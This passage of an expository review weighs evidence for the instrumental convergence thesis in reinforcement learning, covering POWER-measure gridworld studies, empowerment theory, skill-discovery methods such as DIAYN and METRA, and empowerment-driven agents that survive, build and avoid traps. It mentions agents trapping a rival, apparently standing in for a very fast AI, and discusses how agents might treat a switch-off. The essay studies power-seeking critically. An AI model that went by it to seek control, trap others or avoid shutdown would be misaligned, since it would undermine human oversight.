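Harris and Suo first let the agents pass through each other, then added a rule that they could not occupy the same cell. Under this rule, short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they were adjacent, because each blocked one of the other's moves. This gave them a shared interest in staying apart, so the correlation between their POWERs became less negative. For far-sighted agents, the correlation became more negative. A's POWER was highest when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to shut it in. This effect appeared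 fairly abruptly as the discount factor increased.

Trapping another agent is the closest any of these calculations comes to worldly power. But the result is hard to interpret because Harris and Suo gave each pair of positions its own random reward. When A moved, H faced a completely new set of rewards for its next moves. Each agent's goal was therefore partly about where the other agent stood. If one agent wants the other in a particular place and the other has different goals, more freedom for one is likely to mean less success for the other.

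Suppose instead that each agent's rewards depended only on its own position. If the agents could pass through each other, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation over all 961 pairs of positions would be zero. The conflict measured without the ban on sharing a cell must therefore come entirely from goals that concern both positions. With the ban, some conflict would remain because the agents could get in each other's way, but A would have much less reason to keep H in a corridor.

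The set-up also favours A because H prepares for a partner that moves at random, and H can't adapt when A starts to exploit its habits. Harris and Suo chose this to represent a very fast AI, so the results don't apply to agents that learn at similar speeds. Salge and colleagues describe earlier research by Philippe Capdepuy in which several agents each maximised their own empowerment. In some environments one agent could gain only at another's expense, while in others all the agents ended up with high empowerment.

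### Whether the maps are experimental evidence

Harris calls the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". They are good evidence for Goal Realization in these mazes, because some positions help with a wide range of random goals. They also show how the best positions change with the horizon, which would be hard to see without the calculation.

They are much weaker evidence for Goal Pursuit. Value iteration gives each agent the best policy for its reward, so the calculation assumes competent pursuit of a goal instead of testing for it. Also, a map of POWER shows how valuable a position is on average, but not how often agents go there. In reply to a reader, Harris proposed following individual agents and plotting their POWER at each step. He expected it to rise as they moved to junctions and then fall as they left for their final goals. This would be a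 better test because it would measure where agents go, although the agents would still be optimal.

Harris and Suo are more cautious at the end of the series. They say their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples" rather than "a systematic investigation", and that they present only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They also report that the policy they gave A while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly.

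### What high empowerment guarantees about new tasks

Empowerment's inventors hoped it would help an agent with whatever tasks came later. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove a limited version of this and show where it fails. They replace empowerment's fixed number of steps with a random one. The agent picks a skill and follows it, and at each step the run ends with probability 1 − γ. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a skill can react to what happens during the run.

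Effective empowerment is calculated by assuming that the agent chooses uniformly among its skills. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state. A hiker on a summit with trails on every side has high potential empowerment, but if all her skills take her down the same trail to the same spot, her effective empowerment is zero. To maximise potential empowerment, she would go to the summit and stay there, whereas to maximise effective empowerment she would learn to come down by different trails.

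Their main theorem describes potential empowerment as a radius:

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of KL(p ‖ q).

P(s) contains every distribution over future states that the agent can produce from s with some policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different one distribution is from another. In the theorem, q is the distribution whose divergence from the farthest reachable distribution is as small as possible, and that divergence is the potential empowerment. For example, if the agent can reach either of two states with certainty, q gives each a probability of 1/2. Each certain outcome is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit away from q, so the potential empowerment is 1 bit. The best skills all lie at this maximum distance from q.

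Ji and colleagues conclude that empowered states are central states. The theorem alone doesn't show that these states are in the middle of a map, because the centre it refers to is a distribution over futures rather than the agent's current state. The evidence for their position on the map comes from calculations on grids, where potential empowerment was highest in the middle of an open 5 × 5 room.

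They then added a key that opened parts of the room. A policy that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key first and took it to the middle. This is a clearer case of acquiring a resource than the pushable box, because the policy took the key for the places it opened. If the key had opened nothing, the states with and without it would have been mirror images, and carrying it to the middle would not have raised empowerment. But the policy's objective was empowerment itself, so the result does not show that agents with ordinary goals would fetch the key.

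Ji and colleagues also explain empowerment in terms of the time saved by committing to a skill. Suppose four skills lead to four different corners, and the agent wants to reach one of them. It needs four attempts on average if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it sticks to the right skill. The logarithm of this ratio is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which equals the mutual information between skill and corner. They argue that this saving is large at bottlenecks, where the choice of skill decides which region the agent enters. On 8 × 8 grids with a wall, the states with the highest empowerment followed the opening when γ was 0.95. When γ was 0.5, they could instead be in the middle of each side, depending on the layout.

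The result about new tasks assumes that each state's reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread. The agent learns its skills before it sees the rewards, then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. If J is the reward it gets on average and I is the mutual information in nats, then

J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), where c is about 0.8.

The guaranteed reward is therefore about half of I. For example, if four skills lead with certainty to four different states, I is 1.39 nats, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.69. The actual average, with the spread that Ji and colleagues use, is 2.06. An agent with only one skill would average zero. The guarantee supports Goal Realization for goals that treat all states alike, although it can be far below what the agent achieves.

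More empowerment doesn't always mean more reward, even under these assumptions. Ji and colleagues compare a state that offers reliable control over two outcomes with one that offers less reliable control over three. In a version with round numbers, each of the less reliable state's three skills reaches its own target with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. That state has 0.66 bits of empowerment, and the reliable one has 1 bit. But if each outcome's reward has mean 0 and variance 1, the best skill earns 0.59 on average from the less reliable state and 0.56 from the reliable one, because having a third outcome to choose from makes up for the missed targets.

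This guarantee does not hold in continuous spaces. Suppose 1,024 skills end at different points within a centimetre of each other, with γ = 0.9. An observer with perfect sight can nearly always tell them apart, and their mutual information is 0.9 × log₂ 1,024 = 9 bits. If the reward changes only gradually from place to place, all the skills earn almost the same reward. A robot could therefore score extremely well on empowerment by making tiny, precise movements that don't help with any ordinary task.

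The guarantee can also fail in a small environment if goals concern only some of its features. Ji and colleagues prove that a set of skills can carry any amount of information and still give the agent no advantage when rewards vary only in ways the skills don't affect. An agent that can arrange pebbles in a million patterns is highly empowered, but that ability won't help if all its goals are about water. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations of rewards applies here too, since a claim about most goals depends on which goals agents are likely to have.

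Ji and colleagues point out that most skill-learning methods train for effective empowerment from a fixed starting state. This objective rewards skills that spread out from that state and gives the agent no reason to look for a better one.

### Nine states under each measure

An environment with nine states is enough to distinguish these measures. It has two rooms of four cells each and a doorway, D. The agent can move directly between any two cells in the same room, but the doorway connects only to cell A1 in one room and cell B1 in the other. The agent can also stay where it is.

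| Measure | Doorway D | A1 or B1 | Other cells | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States reachable in one step | 3 | 5 | 4 | A1 and B1 |
| States reachable in two steps | 9 | 6 | 5 | D |
| Sum of distances to other states (lower is more central) | 14 | 15 | 20 | D |
| Betweenness, counting each pair of states once | 16 | 15 | 0 | D |
| POWER, γ near 0 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 4/5 | A1 and B1 |
| POWER, γ = 0.999 | 0.89970 | 0.89965 | 0.89940 | D, by very little |
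| POWER, limit as γ approaches 1 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | None |
| Slowest-varying Laplacian eigenvector, ignoring sign | 0 | 1 | 1.26 | Other cells |

The doorway has the lowest one-step empowerment of any state and the highest two-step empowerment. Its empowerment rises from 1.58 to 3.17 bits, while A1's rises only from 2.32 to 2.58. With four or more steps, the agent can reach all nine states from any state, so empowerment is the same everywhere. The doorway also ranks last under Ji and colleagues' definition when γ is small. Bottlenecks therefore have high empowerment only over a suitable horizon, even though every path between the rooms passes through them.

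Betweenness picks the doorway because journeys between all 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of cells in different rooms pass through it. The eigenvector has opposite signs in the two rooms, so an eigenoption that starts in one room runs past the doorway and stops in one of the far cells of the other room. Those cells have a betweenness of 0 and the lowest POWER for a far-sighted agent. Whether discovered subgoals coincide with high-power positions in the same building can therefore depend on the discovery criterion and the measure of power. Tarsney's proof that no ranking of all positions can hold without information about agents' goals is another reason to expect such disagreements.

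With γ = 0.999, the agent's starting position barely affects POWER. A far-sighted agent goes to the cell with the highest reward and stays there, so it loses reward only in the cells it crosses on the way. With nine uniform random rewards, the highest averages 0.9 and the other eight average 0.45, so the agent loses about 0.45 once for each cell it crosses. Over the nine equally likely destinations, it crosses 6 cells in total if it starts from D, 7 from A1 and 12 from one of the far cells. A single step has a weight of only about 0.001, so the doorway's advantage over the worst cell is just 0.0003. A map coloured from its lowest value to its highest would still make the doorway look like the best place by far.

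If such an agent starts in a far cell, it enters the doorway for five of the nine possible destinations but has a reason to stay there for only one, so the doorway is more often a useful subgoal than a final position.

Now suppose the door locks permanently once the agent enters a room. The agent can then reach only four cells, and its POWER in the limit falls from 9/10 to 4/5. This loss of 0.1 is over 300 times the doorway's advantage at γ = 0.999, and it doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1. By this measure, only irreversible losses matter to a very far-sighted agent. But they don't always deter it. An agent at the doorway that knows its goal would still enter a room for eight of the nine destinations, because it needs only the room that contains its goal. For five of the nine destinations, though, being locked in any particular room would be worse than staying free.

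## Skills learned without a task reward

Calculating power exactly requires knowing all of the environment's rules. An agent in an unfamiliar body or building has to learn by trial and error what it can bring about, and without a task it has no reward to learn from. Most skill discovery methods instead reward the agent when a model can correctly guess which skill it is using from the states it visits.

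### The guessing game

At the start of each run, the program draws a random label z, and the agent's policy network receives z as an extra input until the run ends. The program trains a second network, the classifier, to predict z from the states the agent visited, and rewards the agent when the classifier gives the true label a high probability. The labels have no meaning at first. If the agent happens to go slightly further left with label 3 than with the others, the classifier learns to associate those states with label 3, and the agent then gets more reward for going left when it has that label. Over many runs, the difference grows until label 3 has become a skill for going left.

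Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), had the classifier guess from the state in which a run ended. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), had it guess at every step. Their reward in state s is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q(z|s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, and p(z) is the probability with which the program draws that label. With four equally likely skills and a classifier that is 90% sure, the reward is ln(0.9/0.25) = 1.28 nats. A classifier that is certain gives the maximum, ln 4 = 1.39. One that can only guess at random gives 0, and one that puts just 5% on the true label gives −1.61. On average, the reward can't exceed the mutual information between skill and state, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for the skills' effective empowerment.

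DIAYN also gives the agent a bonus for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. This pushes skills apart, because a skill must keep some distance from the others to stay recognisable despite random movements.

### Distinct skills need not go far

Once the classifier assigns a high probability to the correct skill, the agent can gain little more reward. With four skills, raising that probability from 90% to 99% adds 0.10 nats, and raising it from 99% to 100% adds only 0.01.

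Suppose two skills leave a robot on opposite sides of a mark on the floor, and its final position under each skill has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the average positions are 1 cm either side of the mark and the robot stops exactly at one of them, a good classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 88%, and the reward is 0.57 nats. At 2 cm either side, the probability is 99.97%, and the reward is within 0.001 nats of its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Increasing the distance from 2 cm to 10 metres either side would add less than 0.001 nats.

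Many sets of skills therefore score equally well, and training tends to find the easiest. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, holding a different pose for each label is much easier than walking. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022), DIAYN learned only static poses when trained on Ant with a continuous z.

The guessing game can discourage exploration. The classifier will probably guess wrong in a state it has never seen, so the agent loses reward when it discovers one. Gregor and colleagues found that VIC learned options well in familiar regions but failed to reach new ones. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of these methods, describes the same problem and adds that noise in the reward makes training unstable.

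### What the early methods learned

Gregor and colleagues tested VIC mostly on grids. In one version, the second network predicts the agent's individual actions instead of a label. With this version, the agent learned to walk straight through the doors in a 25 × 25 grid of four rooms. Its 25-step runs ended almost uniformly across the reachable cells, which gave 6.0 nats of information, equivalent to about 403 distinguishable end states. Many routes passed through a doorway, but each doorway was only one of about 400 places where a run could end.

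In a 6 × 6 grid with three blocks the agent could push, the information reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 end states. The agent can be in at most 36 cells, so moving the blocks must account for most of the variety. It first learned to move around and only later to use the blocks. It also learned to ignore objects it couldn't affect. When Gregor and colleagues added two distractors that wandered at random through the four rooms, the agent achieved the same empowerment as before.

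In DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues applied the guessing game to simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The ant learned to jump and walk in many curves, though never in a straight line. Some of the half-cheetah and hopper skills scored well on the standard forward-running tasks without being trained on them.

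VIC learns how often to use each skill, while DIAYN chooses every skill with equal probability. Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning the frequencies made the program choose the skills that were already easiest to recognise more often, so the others got less practice and the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces VALOR, a method meant to encourage ways of moving, such as walking in a circle, instead of destinations. VALOR gives the classifier the changes between 11 snapshots spread over the whole run. Standing still produces no change whatever the pose, so the classifier can't tell two still poses apart. Even so, VALOR, VIC and DIAYN, trained with 64 labels each, all found similar ways of moving for the half-cheetah and Ant. DIAYN was slightly more likely to produce skills that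 went to a fixed state and stayed there.

A simulated hand learned to point, to bring its thumb and forefinger together and to make a rude gesture. It also learned poses that would be painful for a person. A complex humanoid called "toddler" learned only 40 skills, all extremely unnatural, in 15,000 rounds of training. Achiam and colleagues argue that natural movements are a tiny fraction of what such a body can do, and that an objective based only on information does not favor them.

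*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS, in which a network predicts the next state from the current state and the skill label z, rather than guessing the label from the state. The reward is high when the true label makes the observed next state much more likely than other labels would, so skills have to be predictable as well as different. The half-cheetah ran in both directions, a humanoid learned stable walks, and Ant rarely flipped over. Sharma and colleagues explain that the method discourages flips because the landing is hard to predict. By the same reasoning, it would not discourage a fall that always ended in the same way, so the robots' staying upright is weak evidence of a general tendency towards self-protection.

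For their main measurements on Ant, Sharma and colleagues gave the prediction network only the robot's position on the floor, so different poses in one place counted as the same. Park and colleagues found that without this restriction, DADS, like DIAYN, learned only poses on Ant. The designer's choice of which differences to count can therefore determine whether a robot learns to walk, just as it determines whether picking up a coin is a bottleneck.

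### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' own method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), drops the guess and rewards travel. A network φ assigns each state a point in a smaller space, and the reward for a move from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The agent earns most by moving as far as possible in the direction z. To stop φ from exaggerating small movements, LSD requires that the points for two states be no further apart than the states themselves:

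‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

If positions are in metres and the two skills have z = 1 and z = −1, a robot that moves 2 cm can earn at most 0.02, while one that moves 10 metres can earn up to 10. This reward has the same form as an eigenoption's reward, with a learned φ in place of the eigenvector, so it also gives the agent no reason to stop at a doorway.

Using LSD's skills, the Ant travelled far in nearly every direction. It covered more ground than with earlier methods, even when those methods had the position hint. A set of 16 separately labelled Ant skills contained five for travelling, six for turning, three poses and two flips. With a simulated robot arm, LSD learned to move an object across a table and lift it in several directions, and again covered the most space. In these tests, however, Park and colleagues had set all the methods to focus on the object.

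Controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD), which Seohong Park and others introduced in 2023, gives more reward for changes that the current skills can't easily produce. A robot arm soon learns to move itself, so those movements earn less reward, and it moves on to harder changes such as moving objects. CSD doesn't reward the arm for being able to use the objects, though its behavior might look like an interest in acquiring them.

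When the agent sees through a camera, two similar images may show places that are far apart. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) therefore measures distance by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It uses the same reward as LSD but requires φ to change by at most 1 per step. In a corridor of five cells, the best φ has the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 along the corridor, and the two skills run to opposite ends. Park and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a version of METRA finds the directions in which the environment is most spread out, measured in steps.

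The METRA paper compares its method with 11 others on simulated bodies and in a kitchen. Only METRA learned to move a quadruped and a humanoid around in various directions from camera images. The floors were coloured so that the agent could work out where it was. Methods that reward novelty mostly produced chaotic movements, because there are almost always new combinations of joint angles to try. In the kitchen, methods were scored on how many of six chosen tasks their skills happened to complete. METRA covered the most states or tasks in most of the environments.

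Researchers still disagree about why METRA works. Chongyi Zheng and colleagues argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2025) that mutual information can largely explain its success. Their method, which is based on mutual information, performs about as well as METRA with fewer components. An agent's tendency to move far may therefore depend as much on how its networks represent states as on an explicit reward for distance.

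If the last cell of a corridor switches the agent off, one METRA skill will go there, as an eigenoption would. If the agent can instead switch itself off in one step from anywhere, the points METRA assigns to all the other states must lie within 1 of the point for "off", and so within 2 of one another, even for places a hundred steps apart. If training enforced this limit fully, the agent would lose most of its reward for travelling. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may be too restrictive where moves are hard to reverse. Most moves in their test environments are easy to reverse, so the results are weak evidence of how such agents would treat shutdown.

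### Use on later tasks

Skills are useful in the sense of Goal Realization if they help with tasks that played no part in choosing them. Eysenbach and colleagues found that an agent needed less training to run with the half-cheetah, hopper and Ant if it started from the best DIAYN skill instead of a random network. They also trained a higher-level controller to choose among previously learned skills. It learned to take the half-cheetah over hurdles and Ant around the corners of a 4-metre square, and did better than several methods that learned to choose single actions. In a simpler test with 25 goals spread evenly over a square, performance improved with more skills.

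Sharma and colleagues got a worse result for DIAYN. A similar controller could not steer Ant to more distant goals with DIAYN's skills, but it could with skills from DADS. DIAYN's skills varied so much from one run to the next that the controller could not rely on where they would end. This suggests that having more skills to choose from helps only if the agent can predict what each one will do. DADS also learns a model of each skill's effects, which the agent can use to plan a route to a new goal without further training. Planning this way worked better than an ordinary model-based method trained on the test goal itself.

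Achiam and colleagues chose a particularly good set of Ant skills learned with VALOR and trained a controller to use it in a maze. The controller did no better than an agent that learned from scratch, though much better than one with a fixed random network in place of the skills. LSD and METRA, which repair earlier methods, did better on later tasks. LSD had the highest reward on all seven of its test tasks, and METRA was the best or nearly the best on five.

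The Unsupervised RL Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad comparison under the same conditions. It gave eight methods up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then 100,000 steps on each of 12 tasks with a walker, a quadruped or a robot arm. The best methods reached 40–70% of the score of an agent that had trained on the task for 2 million steps. Skill-based methods, including DIAYN, did worse as a group than methods that rewarded novelty or varied experience, and no skill-based method had the best average on any task. In 9 of 18 comparisons, more practice without a task reward gave no improvement or made the agent worse. When the agent received exact positions and speeds instead of images, even a randomly initialized network was competitive with most of the methods.

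Other researchers soon closed most of this gap by using learned models of the environment rather than better skills. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores from images for agents that learned such a model first. The benchmark favours this approach because the environment is almost the same in both phases. The paper suggests more general skills as a possible next improvement.

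*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) reports a more recent negative result for DIAYN. None of DIAYN's skills reached the goal in a navigation test, because the environment had too many distinguishable states that were neither goals nor useful. So the evidence that skills learned without a reward can help with later tasks is good for some bodies and for goals that involve moving around, but much weaker for the wide range of final goals in Bostrom's thesis.

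### Optimal skills are specialists

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) work out which skills would be best if training maximised mutual information perfectly. They describe each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. With three states, these shares are the coordinates of a point, and the points the agent can achieve form a flat shape with straight edges, such as a triangle. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal, and each corner is optimal for some such reward.

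The information-maximising skills all lie at corners, because a skill is easiest to recognise when it is as far as possible from the average of all the skills. But the set need not include every corner. Suppose an agent has three actions, each of which sends it to a random state with the following probabilities, wherever it starts:

| Action | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
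| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If a far-sighted agent always repeats the same action, the shares of time it spends in each state are almost equal to these probabilities. The best set of skills has one skill that repeats action 1 and another that repeats action 2, each chosen half the time, which gives 0.31 nats. Adding a third skill that repeats action 3 would lower the total, because its shares of time are too close to the average of the other two. Yet repeating action 3 is best for an agent whose only reward is in state C, since it doubles the time spent there.

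Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases with ties, the number of different skills is at most the number of states, however many labels the designer provides. The set of state distributions that policies can produce may have as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With four actions and ten states, there could be over a million corners but at most ten skills.

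They also prove a more favourable result. Suppose an adversary picks the reward, and the agent is penalised for moving away from its initial distribution over states. The best initial distribution is then the average of the state distributions of the information-maximising skills. This supports using the skills as preparation for unknown tasks, but the proof assumes an idealised way of adapting that real agents don't have.

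The result also makes these skills less suitable for finding convergent subgoals. The instrumental convergence thesis is about what the best plans for different goals have in common, but an information-maximising set contains plans that are each best for some goal and overlap as little as possible.

### Using options and gaining more

Suppose DIAYN is learning four skills that all have to pass through the same doorway. The classifier can't tell from the doorway which skill the agent is using, so it assigns each a probability of 0.25, and the reward is ln(0.25/0.25) = 0. States that every skill must pass through are therefore among the least rewarding for the agent to stay in. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN by default discourages two skills from visiting the same state.

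The agent may still pass through shared states if this leads to more reward later. Eysenbach and colleagues showed this by starting an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. DIAYN's skills overlapped in the hallway and spread out in the room. Leaving the hallway was useful for every skill, which makes it a very small example of a convergent means, but no skill had the exit as its subgoal.

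Bottlenecks can also mark the borders between skills. In a grid, the best set of DIAYN skills divides the cells evenly, and each skill moves at random within its own part. Next to a border, the agent has to avoid moves that would take it into another skill's part, which reduces its bonus for random actions. Short borders reduce this bonus less, and the shortest ones run through doorways. DIAYN can therefore divide the map at the same bottlenecks that Q-Cut and L-Cut use, without sending the agent to stand at the doorway.

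VIC also estimates how many options a state offers, and Gregor and colleagues note that an agent could use this estimate to seek states with more options. But as Ji and colleagues point out, training the skills themselves raises only effective empowerment, so it mainly teaches an agent to use the options it already has.

The number of skills affects whether the agent learns to reach more states. For example, an agent might start in a locked room with 100 cells and a key to a second room of the same size. Four skills can earn the maximum reward by ending in the four corners of the first room, so the agent has no reason to use the key. With 200 skills, the first room has too few cells for each skill to end in a different one. If the classifier receives only the agent's final position, the information about the skill can't exceed ln 100 = 4.61 nats in one room. Using the key raises this limit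 to ln 200 = 5.30 nats. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) makes the related point that a fixed number of options limits how much empowerment VIC can achieve.

This could make an agent acquire a key because of what it opens. But if the classifier's input also includes whether the agent has the key, a key that opens nothing raises the limit just as much, because the agent can end in each of the 100 cells with or without the key.

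### Falls, traps and staying alive

Whether DIAYN agents try to stay alive depends partly on a constant in the reward, log p(z). This term does not affect how well the classifier can recognise a skill, but it changes the sign of the reward. With four skills and a classifier that is 90% sure, log q(z|s) alone gives a reward of −0.11 at every step, so an agent that can end the run early does better by ending it. Subtracting log p(z) raises the reward to 1.28, so the agent gains from every further step. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term partly to encourage the agent to stay alive, and note that designers can remove it when a quick end is desirable. An onlooker might say that one agent wanted to live and the other wanted to die, though they would differ only in this constant.

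VIC provides a less arbitrary example. Gregor and colleagues built a grid where a wrong move sent the agent to a corner from which it rarely escaped. The classifier can't tell apart skills that all end in that corner, so at most one skill could be easy to recognise there. The agent learned to move safely to different parts of the grid, although it received no explicit penalty for being trapped. This fits the prediction that agents with different destinations will all avoid a dead end. But as with the Atari options, the destinations all came from one kind of objective.

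The evidence from simulated bodies is mixed, and the consequences of falling differed between experiments:

| Method and body | What a fall cost | Learned skills |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, half-cheetah | Nothing directly, since the run continued | Running both ways, flips, falling, flopping on its nose |
| DIAYN, hopper | The rest of the run | Hopping or standing throughout, diving, falling at once |
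| DIAYN, Ant | The rest of the run | Walking in curves, jumping, turning on the spot, flipping onto its back |
| VALOR, VIC and DIAYN, Ant | A small penalty | Walking in various directions and at various speeds |
| DADS, half-cheetah and Ant | Less reward if the landing was hard to predict | Running or walking, with few flips |

The half-cheetah's falls are weak evidence against instrumental convergence. Its simulated body can't break, so lying on its nose may be as good as any other recognisable pose. The hopper's falls are harder to explain this way, because a fall ended the run and with it all later reward. Under some skills, the hopper still fell over immediately. Training may only have been incomplete, but rewarding the hopper for staying upright did not reliably produce skills that kept it upright.

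Pictures and videos of selected skills can't show how common falls are. Achiam and colleagues go further and plot the scores of all 192 skills from three training runs of each method. But those scores measure distance and turning, not how often the robot fell or would have hurt itself.

Laskin and colleagues warn that as robots trained this way become more capable, they could unintentionally harm themselves or their surroundings. Some later methods add safety to the objective. In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Sunin Kim and colleagues (2023) set out to learn robot skills that are safe as well as varied, because methods that encourage energetic movement can produce many skills that are too dangerous to use.

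*Do's and Don'ts* (Hyunseung Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that learn to trip, roll or enter hazardous areas. Its method, DoDont, trains a network on fewer than eight videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour. The network then adjusts the reward for distance so that the agent receives more reward for travelling in the desirable way. The agents learned to avoid the hazards, but the preference for avoiding them came from the people who chose the videos.

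## Agents rewarded for control, novelty or staying active

Most skill discovery methods teach an agent to use the options it already has. Other methods reward it for moving to states that offer more options. An agent rewarded for control in this way seeks it as a final goal, so its behaviour can't show that agents with other final goals would seek control as a means.

The behavior of such agents toward things outside their reward is more informative. If an agent rewarded for seeing new things avoids dying, it is using survival as a means to that reward, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The result is weaker evidence for the thesis if the designer defined the reward so that a dead agent scores zero forever and a living one scores more, because avoiding death then follows from the definition.

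### Balancing machines

Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, used potential empowerment to control three simulated machines. At every step, the agent predicted the state each action would lead to, calculated that state's empowerment, and took the action that led to the highest value. It had no task reward, and in the main experiments it was given the machine's physics.

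The first machine was a pendulum that hung straight down, with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent swung it back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top, then kept it upright indefinitely. The agent looked only three actions ahead but behaved almost exactly like a controller optimised to reach the top as fast as possible. When the pendulum is upright, a small push to either side makes it fall that way, so the agent's choices make the most difference there.

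The second machine was a bicycle, which the simulation treated as fallen if it leaned more than 12 degrees. After that, no action had any effect. The agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its falls were physically unavoidable. The third was an acrobot, a two-part machine that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and can bend only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and stayed there, although Jung and colleagues had given it a ready-made balancing action that worked only near the handstand.

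Under the rules, a fallen bicycle responds to nothing, so its empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value. The design therefore penalized falling, even though no points were subtracted for it.

The designers also influenced the behaviour through their choice of settings, and with other settings the agents might not have balanced anything. Jung and colleagues chose the horizon for each machine informally, looking for the shortest one that produced the desired effect. They also added random noise to the simulated outcomes and set its level by trial and error. With too little noise, nearly every action sequence counts as producing a different outcome, so all states look equally empowered, while too much noise prevents the agent from telling the effects of its actions apart.

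Later researchers replaced the exact calculation with neural networks. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) describes a learned policy that reliably swings up a pendulum using continuously variable force. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), agents using three versions of empowerment did the same with a motor limited to 1 newton metre. The pendulum took about 10 to 13 seconds to reach the top, and the agents then needed only tiny forces to keep it there.

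These learned estimates of empowerment can be wrong. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, warn that methods based on a lower bound for the information are often biased and unstable to train. They found that estimates from skill discovery methods matched the known values in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. Their own method balanced a pendulum using only camera images. They treat balancing as a sign that an estimate is accurate, so they would blame a failure to balance on the estimator. Although such experiments test estimators well, they are therefore weak evidence about whether agents seek power.

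### Rebuilding a world of blocks

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent that can rebuild its surroundings, whereas a balancing agent changes only its own position. The agent acts in a small three-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft. It can move, pick up an adjacent block of earth, put it down elsewhere or destroy it, and it can carry one block at a time.

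The agent chose each action by using an exact model of the world to simulate 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from each state it could enter next. It counted how many different locations those sequences reached and moved to the state with the highest count. A typical early count in one test was 55 to 65 locations, or roughly 6 bits. The count did not include what the agent was carrying, so picking up a block raised it only if the block helped the agent reach more locations. This avoids the problem that the useless coin posed for betweenness.

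Salge and colleagues gave the same controller three different bodies and ran each one for 1,000 turns in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lower five levels. An agent that could climb one block dug downwards and built staircases with the earth. A flying agent dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, because they were only in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually did nothing, because it could not have got back out of any hole it dug.

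The climber and the flyer had the same final goal and lived in the same world, but the climber could build with blocks of earth, while the flyer was better off without them. This fits Bostrom's qualification that the value of acquiring a resource depends on what an agent can do with it. It also means that the claim "agents seek resources" is hard to test without first specifying the agent's abilities.

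In a second world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Touching the lava killed the agent, after which its movement commands did nothing. Nearly all the agents immediately fetched a block from a safe distance, placed it over the lava and crossed. Building the bridge took several actions in the right order, although the agent chose only one action at a time. Picking up the block raised the count a little because in some of the simulated sequences the agent used it to cross.

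In a third world, lava spread from one corner and threatened to cover the ground. In most runs, the agent put down a block and stood on it. In others, it dug a shelter and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials. Salge and colleagues emphasise that they set no penalty for death, but a dead agent has no empowerment by definition, so death was already the worst outcome.

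The bridge and the shelter are better evidence of instrumental behaviour than survival is, because nobody wrote the controller to favour building them. They show that one goal can lead an agent to several useful means. Evidence of convergence would require agents with unrelated goals, such as collecting red blocks or sitting in a chosen corner, to build bridges and shelters too.

### When seeking control means staying put

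Some of the agents on lava islands ended up on a single block and stopped moving. The agent that could not climb also barely moved. Oddly, its count of reachable places included the bottoms of holes that it could dig but never would, because not digging kept its options open.

This is a predictable result of making control a final goal. As Turner pointed out, an agent that wants control for some other purpose should eventually use it for that purpose. An agent rewarded only for control has no such purpose, so it keeps the control it has. In their 2013 review of empowerment, Salge and colleagues accept that the measure is not designed for exploration. An agent with high empowerment has no reason to learn more about the rest of its environment, even if it knows little about it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar outcome, in which an agent stays in a fairly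 small area and switches among the many states within reach.

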